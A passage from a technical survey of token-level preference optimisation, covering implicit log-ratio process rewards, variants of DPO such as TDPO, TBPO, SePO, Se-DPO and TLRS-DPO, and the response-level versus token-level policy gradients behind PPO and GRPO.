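Here $y_{\leq t}$ are the first $t$ tokens. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response is $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$, which equals the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the rest. The formula holds because the ratio for the rest averages to 1 over the reference model's continuations, which leaves only the ratio for the prefix. In the tree, the log-ratio totals of the two endings after B are 1.145 and −4.855. Their exponential average is $\log(\tfrac12e^{1.145}+\tfrac12e^{-4.855})=0.454$, the score of B.

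The identity holds for any two language models that give every token a positive probability, even if one has random weights. So it guarantees that the scores of prefixes agree with the model's own scores for finished responses, but not that either set of scores is correct.

Yuan and colleagues tested their models with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes $N$ solutions and the reward model picks one. They trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. On 500 test problems, with solutions from three language models, the DPO version picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average. Their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many continuations, reached 47.8% and needed at least 38 times as much computation. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version did not improve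 it, though Yuan and colleagues warn that these labels are noisy.

Much of this ability came from the starting model. Before any training on these data, picking solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's log-probabilities gave a correct solution 45.8% of the time. A random solution is correct about 39% of the time, so the starting model's scores account for more than half of the improvement over random choice.

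DPO also reduced the model's accuracy at solving the problems from 45.2% to 25.8%. This can't happen at the optimum, because the reference model is one of the candidate policies and the optimal policy must earn at least as much reward. Since the labels reward correct answers, the trained model's log-ratios can't have been the optimal advantages, even though they ranked solutions well.

A model can choose among finished solutions without knowing where a bad one went wrong. The ProcessBench benchmark tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step, or recognize that every step is correct. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, the benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, so a model can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

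*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) applied this test to the log-ratio method of Yuan and colleagues. Scoring each step by the sum of log-ratios from the start of the solution gave an average F1 of 23.8, while summing over only the step itself gave 25.4. The theory explains why the second score was higher. If the reward comes at the end, the sum from the start measures how good the position is compared with the start, so a bad step can still score well after several good ones. The sum over the step alone measures how much that step changed the position.

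The choice of cut-off may also matter. Both scoring methods turn the log-ratio into a probability with the function $\sigma$. With a cut-off of 0.5, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses for its own method, every step with a negative log-ratio would count as wrong, even though correct steps can also have negative log-ratios.

Explicit step labels don't guarantee a much better result. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels had an F1 of about 29, not far above the log-ratio method. A model trained on step labels they guessed from the final outcome, with an adjustment for noise, scored 53.0. But guessed labels aren't reliable either, since a model trained on them scored very low in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, where the best model had large-scale step supervision. The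 experimental set-ups differ, so small gaps between papers mean little. Still, an F1 of about 25 is hard to reconcile with the idea that response-level training reliably finds the tokens at fault.

### Dependence on wording

An ordinary reward model scores a response using the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the log-ratio depends on the probability of each exact token. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that log-ratio rewards consistently did worse than ordinary reward models on new data. To look for the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss.

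In a controlled test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Ordinary reward models and models using log-ratio rewards both learned the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still right every time, but the log-ratio rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues trace this to how training changes the probabilities. The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of others, and lowering the probability of one way of disagreeing can raise the probability of another.

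With real datasets and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the differences were usually smaller. The table shows the share of pairs each kind of model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Log-ratio reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
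| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Log-ratio rewards do better in the third row, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. Their tests cover only complete responses. But a response's score is the sum of its token scores, so when a paraphrase gets the wrong total, at least one of its token scores must be wrong.

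Razin and colleagues also reject the explanation that log-ratio rewards do badly because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but couldn't produce a single valid cycle. Unlike the drop in accuracy that Yuan and colleagues observed, this result is compatible with the theory, because a log-ratio measures how much a response's probability has grown, and a very small probability can grow a thousandfold and still be small.

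### Training only on selected tokens

In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use log-ratio rewards to decide which tokens to train on. Their method, SePO, trains a small "oracle" model with DPO. It then scores every token in the dataset by the log of the ratio between its probability under the oracle and its probability under the oracle's reference model. SePO keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores from each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest scores from each rejected response.

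A larger model then trains on these tokens alone. If $S(y)$ is the set of selected tokens in a response, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big),\qquad u(y)=\frac{\gamma}{|S(y)|}\sum_{t\in S(y)}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the scale and is not a discount factor. Apart from the selection, this is close to SimPO, since it averages over tokens and has no reference model.

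Yang and colleagues cite token rewards assigned by GPT-4 as motivation for the selection. About 36% of the tokens in preferred chat responses accounted for 80% of the reward. That concentration depends on how GPT-4 divided the total among tokens, which whole-response comparisons can't confirm. SePO's own scores have a firmer basis if they approximate the advantage, because reward shaping doesn't change the advantage.

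With an oracle of about 1 billion parameters, SePO had the highest win rate on Arena-Hard for all five models that Yang and colleagues trained. For LLaMA2-Chat-13B, it reached 15.5%, against 14.7% for SimPO and 13.5% for DPO. It did less well in mathematics and coding, where it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning the model is supposed to learn.

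A bad selection of tokens clearly does harm. When the oracle had seen less than 40% of the data, the smallest model scored worse on AlpacaEval 2 after training than before, and for the 13B model the threshold was 70%. It is less clear that a good selection beats using nearly all the tokens. For LLaMA2-Chat-7B, the length-corrected win rate rose from 8.4% with a tenth of the tokens to 14.8% with half of them, then stayed at about 14.7% with larger shares. SimPO scored 13.6%, so SePO's lead over it for this model may come from other differences in the training rather than from leaving tokens out.

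The set of important tokens also changes during DPO training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of the log-ratio rewards and found that the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the final top 20%. In a separate run in which token weights were learned during training, the early and final top 20% shared 33.6% of their tokens, compared with about 20% expected by chance. A method that selects tokens once, as SePO does, may therefore choose quite different tokens depending on when the oracle stops training.

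## Where do token-level variants of DPO depart from it?

The DPO loss is already a sum over tokens, and its optimum is the same in the sequence-level and token-level descriptions. Several later methods change that sum, usually to control individual tokens more closely. This can change which policy best fits people's choices, even when the new loss comes from the same Bradley-Terry model.

The best-known example is TDPO, from *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They objected that DPO measures divergence from the reference model over the whole response, although the model generates one token at a time. By the chain rule, however, the divergence over the whole response already equals the expected sum of the divergences at its prefixes. TDPO's more important change is the value it gives to an unfinished response.

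### Improving on the reference model one token at a time

Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ be the average reward still to come if the model produces token $a$ after prefix $s$ and the reference model writes everything after that. Let $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the average of $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ over the reference model's own choice of $a$. The advantage $A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)-V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ measures how much better $a$ is than a typical reference token. At each prefix, TDPO looks for the policy that maximises

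$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Zeng and colleagues took the idea from trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small, safe steps. Each prefix is a separate problem, and its solution has a familiar form:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

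DPO's optimal policy has the same form but uses the soft Q-value, which assumes that the trained model will also choose the later tokens well. If $G$ is the reward still to come after prefix $s$, and we average over the reference model's continuations, the two values of the prefix are

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{G/\beta}\big]\ \text{ for DPO},\qquad V_{\text{ref}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[G]\ \text{ for TDPO}.$$

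By Jensen's inequality, TDPO's value is never larger than DPO's. In the A/B tree with a model-chosen second token, TDPO's target is the policy of the network in an earlier example, which gave prefix B a value of 0 instead of 2.31. Both methods choose the second token in the same way because it ends the response.

| | Reference model | TDPO's target | DPO's target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
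| Probability of the good ending after B | 0.50 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| Expected reward | 0.500 | 1.534 | 2.563 |
| KL penalty | 0 | 0.293 | 0.708 |
| KL-regularised objective | 0.500 | 1.241 | 1.855 |

The causal policy chose the same 27% when the environment flipped the coin. TDPO's target treats the reference model's later tokens as if the environment supplied them, even though training will change them.

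TDPO's target still can't have a lower expected reward than the reference model. The reference model scores zero on TDPO's objective at every prefix, so the optimal policy scores at least zero, and its average advantage can't be negative. Zeng and colleagues prove that a non-negative average advantage at every prefix guarantees an expected reward at least as high as the reference model's.

When $\beta$ is small, TDPO's target can have a much lower average reward than DPO's. At $\beta=0.1$, Zeng and colleagues' default, TDPO's target produces B about once in 22,000 responses, and its average reward is about 1. DPO's target almost always produces B followed by the good ending, for an average reward of about 3.

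TDPO's target comes from one round of improvement, and repeating the improvement would close the gap to DPO's optimum. The first round corrects the last token of each response. If we then recompute the values for the new policy, including its KL penalty against the original reference model, another round corrects the token before it. The tree needs two rounds to reach DPO's optimum, and responses of at most $T$ tokens need at most $T$ rounds.

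### The sequential KL correction

To fit TDPO's target to comparisons, we need the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

Averaging both sides over the reference model's tokens turns the left side into $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ and the log-ratio into a negative KL divergence:

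$$V_{\text{ref}}(s)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\beta\log Z(s)$$

When we subtract this from the previous equation, $Z(s)$ drops out at every prefix:

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Along a response, the intermediate values cancel as they did for DPO, so the advantages add up to $r(x,y)-V_{\text{ref}}(x)$. With $\ell(y)$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole response, as before, the reward is

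$$r(x,y)=V_{\text{ref}}(x)+\ell(y)+\beta D(y),\qquad D(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

The quantity $D(y)$ is the sequential KL. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model cancels $V_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and gives the loss of the basic version, TDPO1:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)-\beta\big[D(y_l)-D(y_w)\big]\Big)$$

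The KL divergence in $D$ runs in the opposite direction from the one in the objective. The KL in the objective averages over tokens that the trained model produces. The KL in $D$, called the forward KL, averages over the reference model's tokens, and it becomes large when the trained model assigns very low probability to tokens the reference model often produces. Computing it requires both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, while DPO needs only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the responses.

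For TDPO's target in the tree, the terms are:

| Ending | True reward | $\ell$ | $D$ | $\ell+D$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.380 | 0.120 | 0.500 |
| B, then the good ending | 3 | 0.071 | 2.429 | 2.500 |
| B, then the bad ending | −3 | −5.929 | 2.429 | −3.500 |

Every sum is below the true reward by 0.5, the reference model's expected reward at the prompt. TDPO therefore predicts that people prefer the good ending to A 88% of the time, as DPO does. But TDPO's policy has increased the probability of A by a larger factor than that of the good ending, and the sequential KL makes up the difference.

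Both methods can thus fit the same comparisons perfectly with different policies. More comparisons wouldn't show which policy is right, because comparisons determine only rewards. If the goal is to maximise the KL-regularised objective, DPO's policy is the right one.

### The stop-gradient and the factor α

Training can lower the TDPO1 loss by reducing the sequential KL on the rejected response, but also by increasing it on the preferred one. Zeng and colleagues wanted only the reduction. Their second version, TDPO2, treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant when it computes the update, an operation called a stop-gradient and written $\mathrm{sg}$. It also multiplies the correction by a factor $\alpha$:

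$$-\log\sigma\Big(\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)-\alpha\beta\big[D(y_l)-\mathrm{sg}\big(D(y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Leaving the stop-gradient aside for a moment, we can work out what $\alpha$ does to the target. For $\ell(y)+\alpha\beta D(y)$ to match the reward up to a constant, the value of each prefix must be

$$V_\alpha(s)=(1-\alpha)\,\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}+\alpha\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

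where $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V_\alpha(s')$. So $\alpha=0$ gives DPO's target, $\alpha=1$ gives TDPO's, and values in between mix the two ways of averaging. At $\alpha=0.5$, prefix B has a value of 1.15, the policy chooses it 54% of the time, and the KL-regularised objective is 1.70.

When $\alpha$ is above 1, the formula can give a value lower than the reward of the worst possible ending. At $\alpha=5$, B has a value of −9.2, although its worst ending has a reward of −3. Zeng and colleagues tried $\alpha$ from 1 to 5, found that high settings made the reward difficult to optimise, and settled on 0.5. The difficulty may be partly due to an overly pessimistic target.

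The stop-gradient moves the end point of training again. Suppose the policy already predicts correctly that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$. In DPO, the updates from the two possible labels then cancel on average. In TDPO2, the log-ratio terms still cancel, but the average gradient of the loss is

$$p(1-p)\,\alpha\beta\,\nabla\big[D(y_1)+D(y_2)\big]$$

because each label allows an update only to the rejected response's divergence. Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference model on both responses. The pull is strongest when people are evenly divided and disappears when they all agree. TDPO2 therefore has an extra regulariser that doesn't appear in the objective it started from.

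### What the correction bought

Zeng and colleagues accepted a different target because, when they trained GPT-2 Large with DPO to write positive continuations of film reviews, the sequential KL grew much faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. Both versions of TDPO achieved higher reward at a given divergence, and TDPO2 kept the divergence on rejected responses closer to that on preferred ones.

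They also trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They measured the accuracy of its responses relative to the dataset's preferred ones, and the entropy of 25 sampled responses as an indicator of diversity. One of their baselines was a form of DPO derived from a forward KL penalty.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
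| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

TDPO1, whose loss follows from the derivation, increases entropy a great deal but accuracy by only 0.65 points. Most of the gain in accuracy comes with the stop-gradient and $\alpha$, which Zeng and colleagues chose by looking at the updates. Higher entropy could also mean the model has moved less from its reference, and a DPO run with a larger $\beta$ would have tested this.

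This is consistent with DPO's target having the higher objective in the tree, because the policies compared there fit unlimited data perfectly. With limited data, DPO's loss depends only on the tokens that appear in the responses, so the probabilities of all other tokens can drift. The sequential KL depends on the whole vocabulary at each prefix, so it may limit that drift.

*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the correction for models that describe images. It moved the difference in sequential KL out of the logistic function and added it to the loss as a separate term with a weight of 0.1, so the term no longer follows from the Bradley-Terry model. The published formula also reverses the term's sign, so minimising the term would increase the divergence on rejected responses. *CHiP* reduced hallucinations more than DPO did, but it also changed the treatment of segments and images,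 so its overall results are weak evidence of this term's effect.

### A preference model at every prefix

TDPO keeps the assumption that people compare whole responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, replace it. Their method, TBPO, assumes a Bradley-Terry comparison at each position $t$ between the next token of the preferred response and the next token of the rejected one:

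$$P(a_w\succ a_l\mid s_w,s_l)=\sigma\big(S(s_w,a_w)-S(s_l,a_l)\big)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the two prefixes at that position, which usually differ after the first few tokens. The score $S$ is $Q_{\text{ref}}$ in a variant called TBPO-Q and $A_{\text{ref}}$ in one called TBPO-A. Substituting TDPO's formula for $Q_{\text{ref}}$ gives the log-odds for TBPO-Q:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid s_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid s_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_l\mid s_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid s_l)}+\beta\log\frac{Z(s_w)}{Z(s_l)}$$

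The last term corrects for comparing tokens after different prefixes. If the preferred response is already in a better position, the next token gets less of the credit. TBPO-Q trains a small extra network to predict $\log Z$. In TBPO-A, the correction is a difference between two forward KL divergences, which Nguyen and colleagues estimate from the two models' probabilities. They average the loss over positions up to the end of the shorter response. They use a family of losses based on Bregman divergences, which includes DPO's logistic loss. All losses in this family have the same minimum if the network is flexible enough and the preference model is correct.

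Nguyen and colleagues prove that this minimum is the optimal policy for TDPO's objective, so even in theory, TBPO has a different optimum from DPO. The proof also assumes that labels follow the token-level model, but people label whole responses.

In the tree, both responses have the same prefix at the first token, so the corrections vanish and both variants assume that B beats A 27% of the time. If the pairs come from the reference model, however, B wins 45% of the time, as it did when we cut responses to one token. TBPO fits these labels and chooses B with probability 0.45, compared with 0.27 for TDPO and 0.79 for DPO. The objective is 1.58, so in this case the failed assumption happens to bring the policy closer to DPO's optimum.

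Combining token-level preferences into a preference between responses also causes a problem. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the probabilities across positions to get the probability that one response beats another. If a response has a 70% chance of winning at each of two positions, it wins overall with probability 49% and loses with probability 9%, leaving 42% unaccounted for.

The experiments are more favourable than the theory. Nguyen and colleagues report averages over six tests of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness:

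| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TBPO without the prefix correction | not reported | 68.37 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

TDPO beats DPO on one model and loses to it on the other. For Llama, TBPO keeps about half of its lead over DPO without the prefix correction. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the near tie between TBPO-Q and TBPO-A to both estimating the same correction, but their formulas give different corrections whenever the two prefixes have different values under the reference model. A simpler explanation is that having some correction helps and its exact form matters little.

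TBPO also did well on dialogue. On 200 held-out prompts from Anthropic's dataset, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rated TBPO-A's response above the dataset's preferred one 96% of the time, and DPO's 87.5% of the time. But the starting model won 86.5% of the time before any preference training, so this test leaves little room for methods to differ. On the same four GPUs, DPO took 1 hour 52 minutes to train, TDPO 2 hours 29 minutes, TBPO-A 2 hours 38 minutes and TBPO-Q 2 hours 52 minutes.

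### A KL penalty that varies with the prefix

Another way to treat tokens differently is to vary $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, from token to token. The token-level derivation of DPO still works when $\beta$ varies, but the response-level formula doesn't, because it divides the total reward by a single $\beta$.

Let $\beta(s)$ be a positive coefficient that depends only on the prefix, and let the objective be the expected reward minus the sum of $\beta(s_t)$ times the KL divergence at each prefix. The soft value becomes

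$$V(s)=\beta(s)\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta(s)}$$

and the reward for a token becomes

$$r(s_t,y_t)=\beta(s_t)\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$$

The coefficient multiplies the log-ratio but not the values, so the values cancel as they do in ordinary DPO and leave an exact loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\sum_t\beta(s_t^w)\log\frac{\pi(y_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\sum_t\beta(s_t^l)\log\frac{\pi(y_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)$$

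Suppose the tree has a coefficient of 1 at the prompt and 2 at prefix B. The value of B falls from 2.31 to 1.71, and the policy chooses B 67% of the time. After B, it chooses the good ending 95.3% of the time instead of 99.75%. The weighted log-ratios along the paths to the three endings sum to −0.417, 1.583 and −4.417, each 1.417 below that ending's true reward.

The coefficient can depend on anything the prefix determines, such as the position or the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. D²PO fits this pattern because it multiplies log-ratios by powers of a discount factor. Its loss is exact for people who don't discount later rewards, if we want the KL penalty to shrink with every token.

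A coefficient $\beta(s,a)$ that also depends on the token produced is another matter. If we maximise reward minus the average of $\beta(s,a)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$, the reward for a token becomes

$$r(s,a)=\beta(s,a)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V(s)-V(s')+\Big[\beta(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\beta(s,b)\big]\Big]$$

The term in brackets is zero when all tokens at a prefix have the same coefficient. Otherwise it varies between responses, and the weighted loss leaves it out. The average is also no longer a proper penalty, because it can be negative. For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely under the reference model and have coefficients 1 and 2. The optimal policy gives 65% probability to the token with coefficient 1, even though neither token earns any reward.

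When the weights depend on which response won, the loss more clearly fails to match any model of how people choose. Suppose two responses have log-ratio totals of 1 and 0, and the loss doubles the total of whichever response lost. It then gives the response with the higher total a 73% chance of winning and the other a 12% chance, which don't add up to 100%.

### Credits that grow when the penalty shrinks

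*Se-DPO* starts from a penalty coefficient $\beta_t$ at each position, as in the exact derivation, but then solves each position for the immediate reward alone, ignoring the value of later tokens. If the reward comes only at the end token, the solution matches the reference model at every earlier position. The solution also contains a normalising term that the next step doesn't subtract. According to a footnote, these terms generally don't cancel between the two responses, and the loss is an approximation. If the future value were included, they would cancel for any coefficient that depends only on the prefix.

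The method then defines a token's credit as $c_t=\beta/\beta_t$ and multiplies the ordinary log-ratio reward by it, so the total weight on the log-ratio is $\beta^2/\beta_t$, whereas the exact weight is $\beta_t$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta_t=0.05$, the method uses a weight of 0.2, but the exact weight is 0.05.

The direction is reversed. The larger the weight on a log-ratio, the smaller the change in probability needed to produce the difference in reward that people's choices imply. In the tree, doubling the penalty at B should lower the probability of the good ending from 99.75% to 95.3%. But the reversed weight is ½ instead of 2, so a policy that fits the data with it chooses the good ending more than 99.999% of the time.

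In practice, however, training doesn't reach a perfect fit, and increasing a token's weight also makes the updates to that token larger. So over a single pass through the data, the probabilities of high-credit tokens may move further from the reference model's, as intended.

The credits depend on more than the prefix. A small network computes them from the reference model's entropy at the position and the size of the sampled token's current log-ratio. The method then divides each credit by the average over the whole response, including later tokens. Of these inputs, only the entropy meets the condition for an exact loss.

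*Se-DPO* also gives a statistical argument for its weights that doesn't depend on the KL penalty. If each log-ratio is a noisy estimate of a token's true reward, the weighted sum with the least variance for a fixed amount of signal gives each token a weight proportional to its reward's size divided by its noise variance. This is a reason to emphasise tokens with clear signals. But a weighted sum of true token rewards isn't the total reward, so the weights reduce noise but also change the target.

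With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labels from the reward model ArmoRM, the method won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 43.3% on Arena-Hard, while DPO won 40.8% and 36.2%. Freezing the credits early in training lowered the method's win rates to 41.2% and 38.3%, which supports updating them. But on MT-Bench, which tests conversations with several turns, the model's score fell from 7.9 out of 10 before this training to 6.9, while DPO scored 8.2. *Se-DPO* does not explain why the method did worse than DPO on MT-Bench but better on the other two benchmarks.

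### Penalising tokens in rejected responses

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on risky tokens in the rejected response. A token counts as risky if the trained model gives it an unusually high log-ratio compared with the rest of that response. The penalty is the average risk of the tokens above a threshold, and its weight grows during training.

This penalty depends on both the sampled token and the label, and Ji and Wan don't derive it from a KL-regularised objective. It also continues to act after DPO has reached its optimum. In the tree, people reject the good ending in favour of A 12% of the time. The good ending's tokens have positive log-ratios because the optimal policy should favour them, but when people reject that ending, the method can treat its tokens as risky and lower their probabilities.

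Ji and Wan report that their method has a win rate of 73.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 62.8% for DPO, and 64.1% on Arena-Hard, against 51.2%. When they flipped 20% of the labels, their method's AlpacaEval win rate fell by 2.9% and DPO's fell by 8.7%. How much the token scores contribute is less clear. On a subset of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the full method raised accuracy from 72.4% to 80.7%, and a version without token-level scoring reached 75.1%.

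The table lists the target of each method, assuming a flexible network and enough data.

| Method | Assumed preference model | Objective whose optimum it targets | Keeps DPO's optimum? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Bradley-Terry on total reward | Expected reward minus $\beta$ times KL | Yes |
| TDPO1 | Bradley-Terry on total reward | One-token improvement on the reference model, using $Q_{\text{ref}}$ | No |
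| TDPO2 | Bradley-Terry on total reward | No exact objective; $\alpha$ mixes DPO's and TDPO1's values, and the stop-gradient adds a pull towards the reference model | No |
| TBPO | Bradley-Terry at each position, across different prefixes | The same as TDPO1, if labels follow the token-level model | No |
| DPO with $\beta(s)$ | Bradley-Terry on total reward | Expected reward minus KL weighted by $\beta(s)$ | Only if $\beta(s)$ is the constant $\beta$ |
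| Se-DPO | Logistic function of credit-weighted log-ratios | No exact objective; approximates a varying KL penalty, with the weights reversed | No |
| TLRS-DPO | Bradley-Terry on total reward, with a separate penalty on the rejected response | None derived | No |

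## If the optimal policy is the same, why does training differ?

Training starts from the reference model and approaches the optimum in many small steps, each computed from a sample of responses. The sequence-level and token-level descriptions have the same optimum, but that doesn't determine which steps training takes, and the first steps can go in the wrong direction.

In the A/B tree with a model-chosen second token, the optimal policy chooses B 79% of the time. But at the start of training the second token is random, so B has an average reward of 0 while A has a reward of 1. The gradient therefore raises the probability of A at the first token and of the good ending at the second. With one logit for each choice and very small steps, the probability of B falls from 0.50 to about 0.47, starts rising once the second-token choice has improved enough, and eventually reaches 0.79. The model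 learns about the second token only from responses that begin with B, so a large early step towards A would slow the recovery.

### Two estimates of one gradient

Let $r_t$ be the reward for token $t$ minus its KL term, as in PPO-based RLHF, and let $G_t=r_t+\dots+r_T$ be the reward-to-go, the sum from token $t$ to the end. The response-level gradient of the objective $J$ multiplies the total reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability:

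$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[G_1\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_1\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The token-level gradient gives each token only the rewards that come with it or after it:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The difference between them consists of rewards from before token $t$. Once we know the prefix $s_t$, those rewards are fixed numbers, and they multiply a quantity whose average is zero:

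$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\big]=\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s_t)=\nabla 1=0$$

So the two gradients have the same expectation. This holds even when transitions are random, because a token can't affect earlier rewards. If the only reward comes at the end token and there is no KL penalty, $G_t=G_1$ for every $t$ and the two estimates are equal for every response. With a KL penalty, the response-level estimate also includes the earlier tokens' KL terms, which add noise but don't change the expected gradient.

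For the same reason, we can subtract a baseline, which is any function of the prefix, from $G_t$ without changing the average gradient. PPO's baseline comes from its value model, called a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic, so it samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation.

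A critic can also replace part of the reward-to-go with a prediction, which is riskier. The table gives the estimated gradient for the logit of B in the tree when the policy is still the reference model.

| Response | No baseline | Baseline of 0.5 | Critic values prefix B at 0 | Critic values prefix B at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (probability 1/2) | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B, good ending (1/4) | 1.50 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
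| B, bad ending (1/4) | −1.50 | −1.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 1.19 | 1.13 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last two columns keep the baseline of 0.5 but replace the reward that followed with the critic's value of B. In this example, a correct critic removes all the variance, and an incorrect one reverses the sign of the gradient. PPO mixes sampled rewards and the critic's predictions using a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ it uses the full sampled reward, and the critic is only a baseline. At $\lambda=0$ it looks one token ahead and uses the critic's prediction for the rest.

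### Two hundred small changes

The identity holds for responses sampled from the current policy. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so engineers usually split a batch of responses into several parts and make an update with each. After the first update, the remaining responses come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. An importance ratio corrects for this by giving more weight to responses that have become more likely.

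PPO and GRPO compute a separate ratio for each token:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Each token's probability ratio is also clipped. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become more than 20% more likely. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below a lower limit such as 0.8.

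Suppose a response has 200 tokens and each has a ratio of 1.01. Every token is well within the limit. But the ratio for the whole response is the product, $1.01^{200}\approx7.3$, so the model has become about seven times as likely to produce this response. If every ratio were 0.99 instead, the product would be about 0.13.

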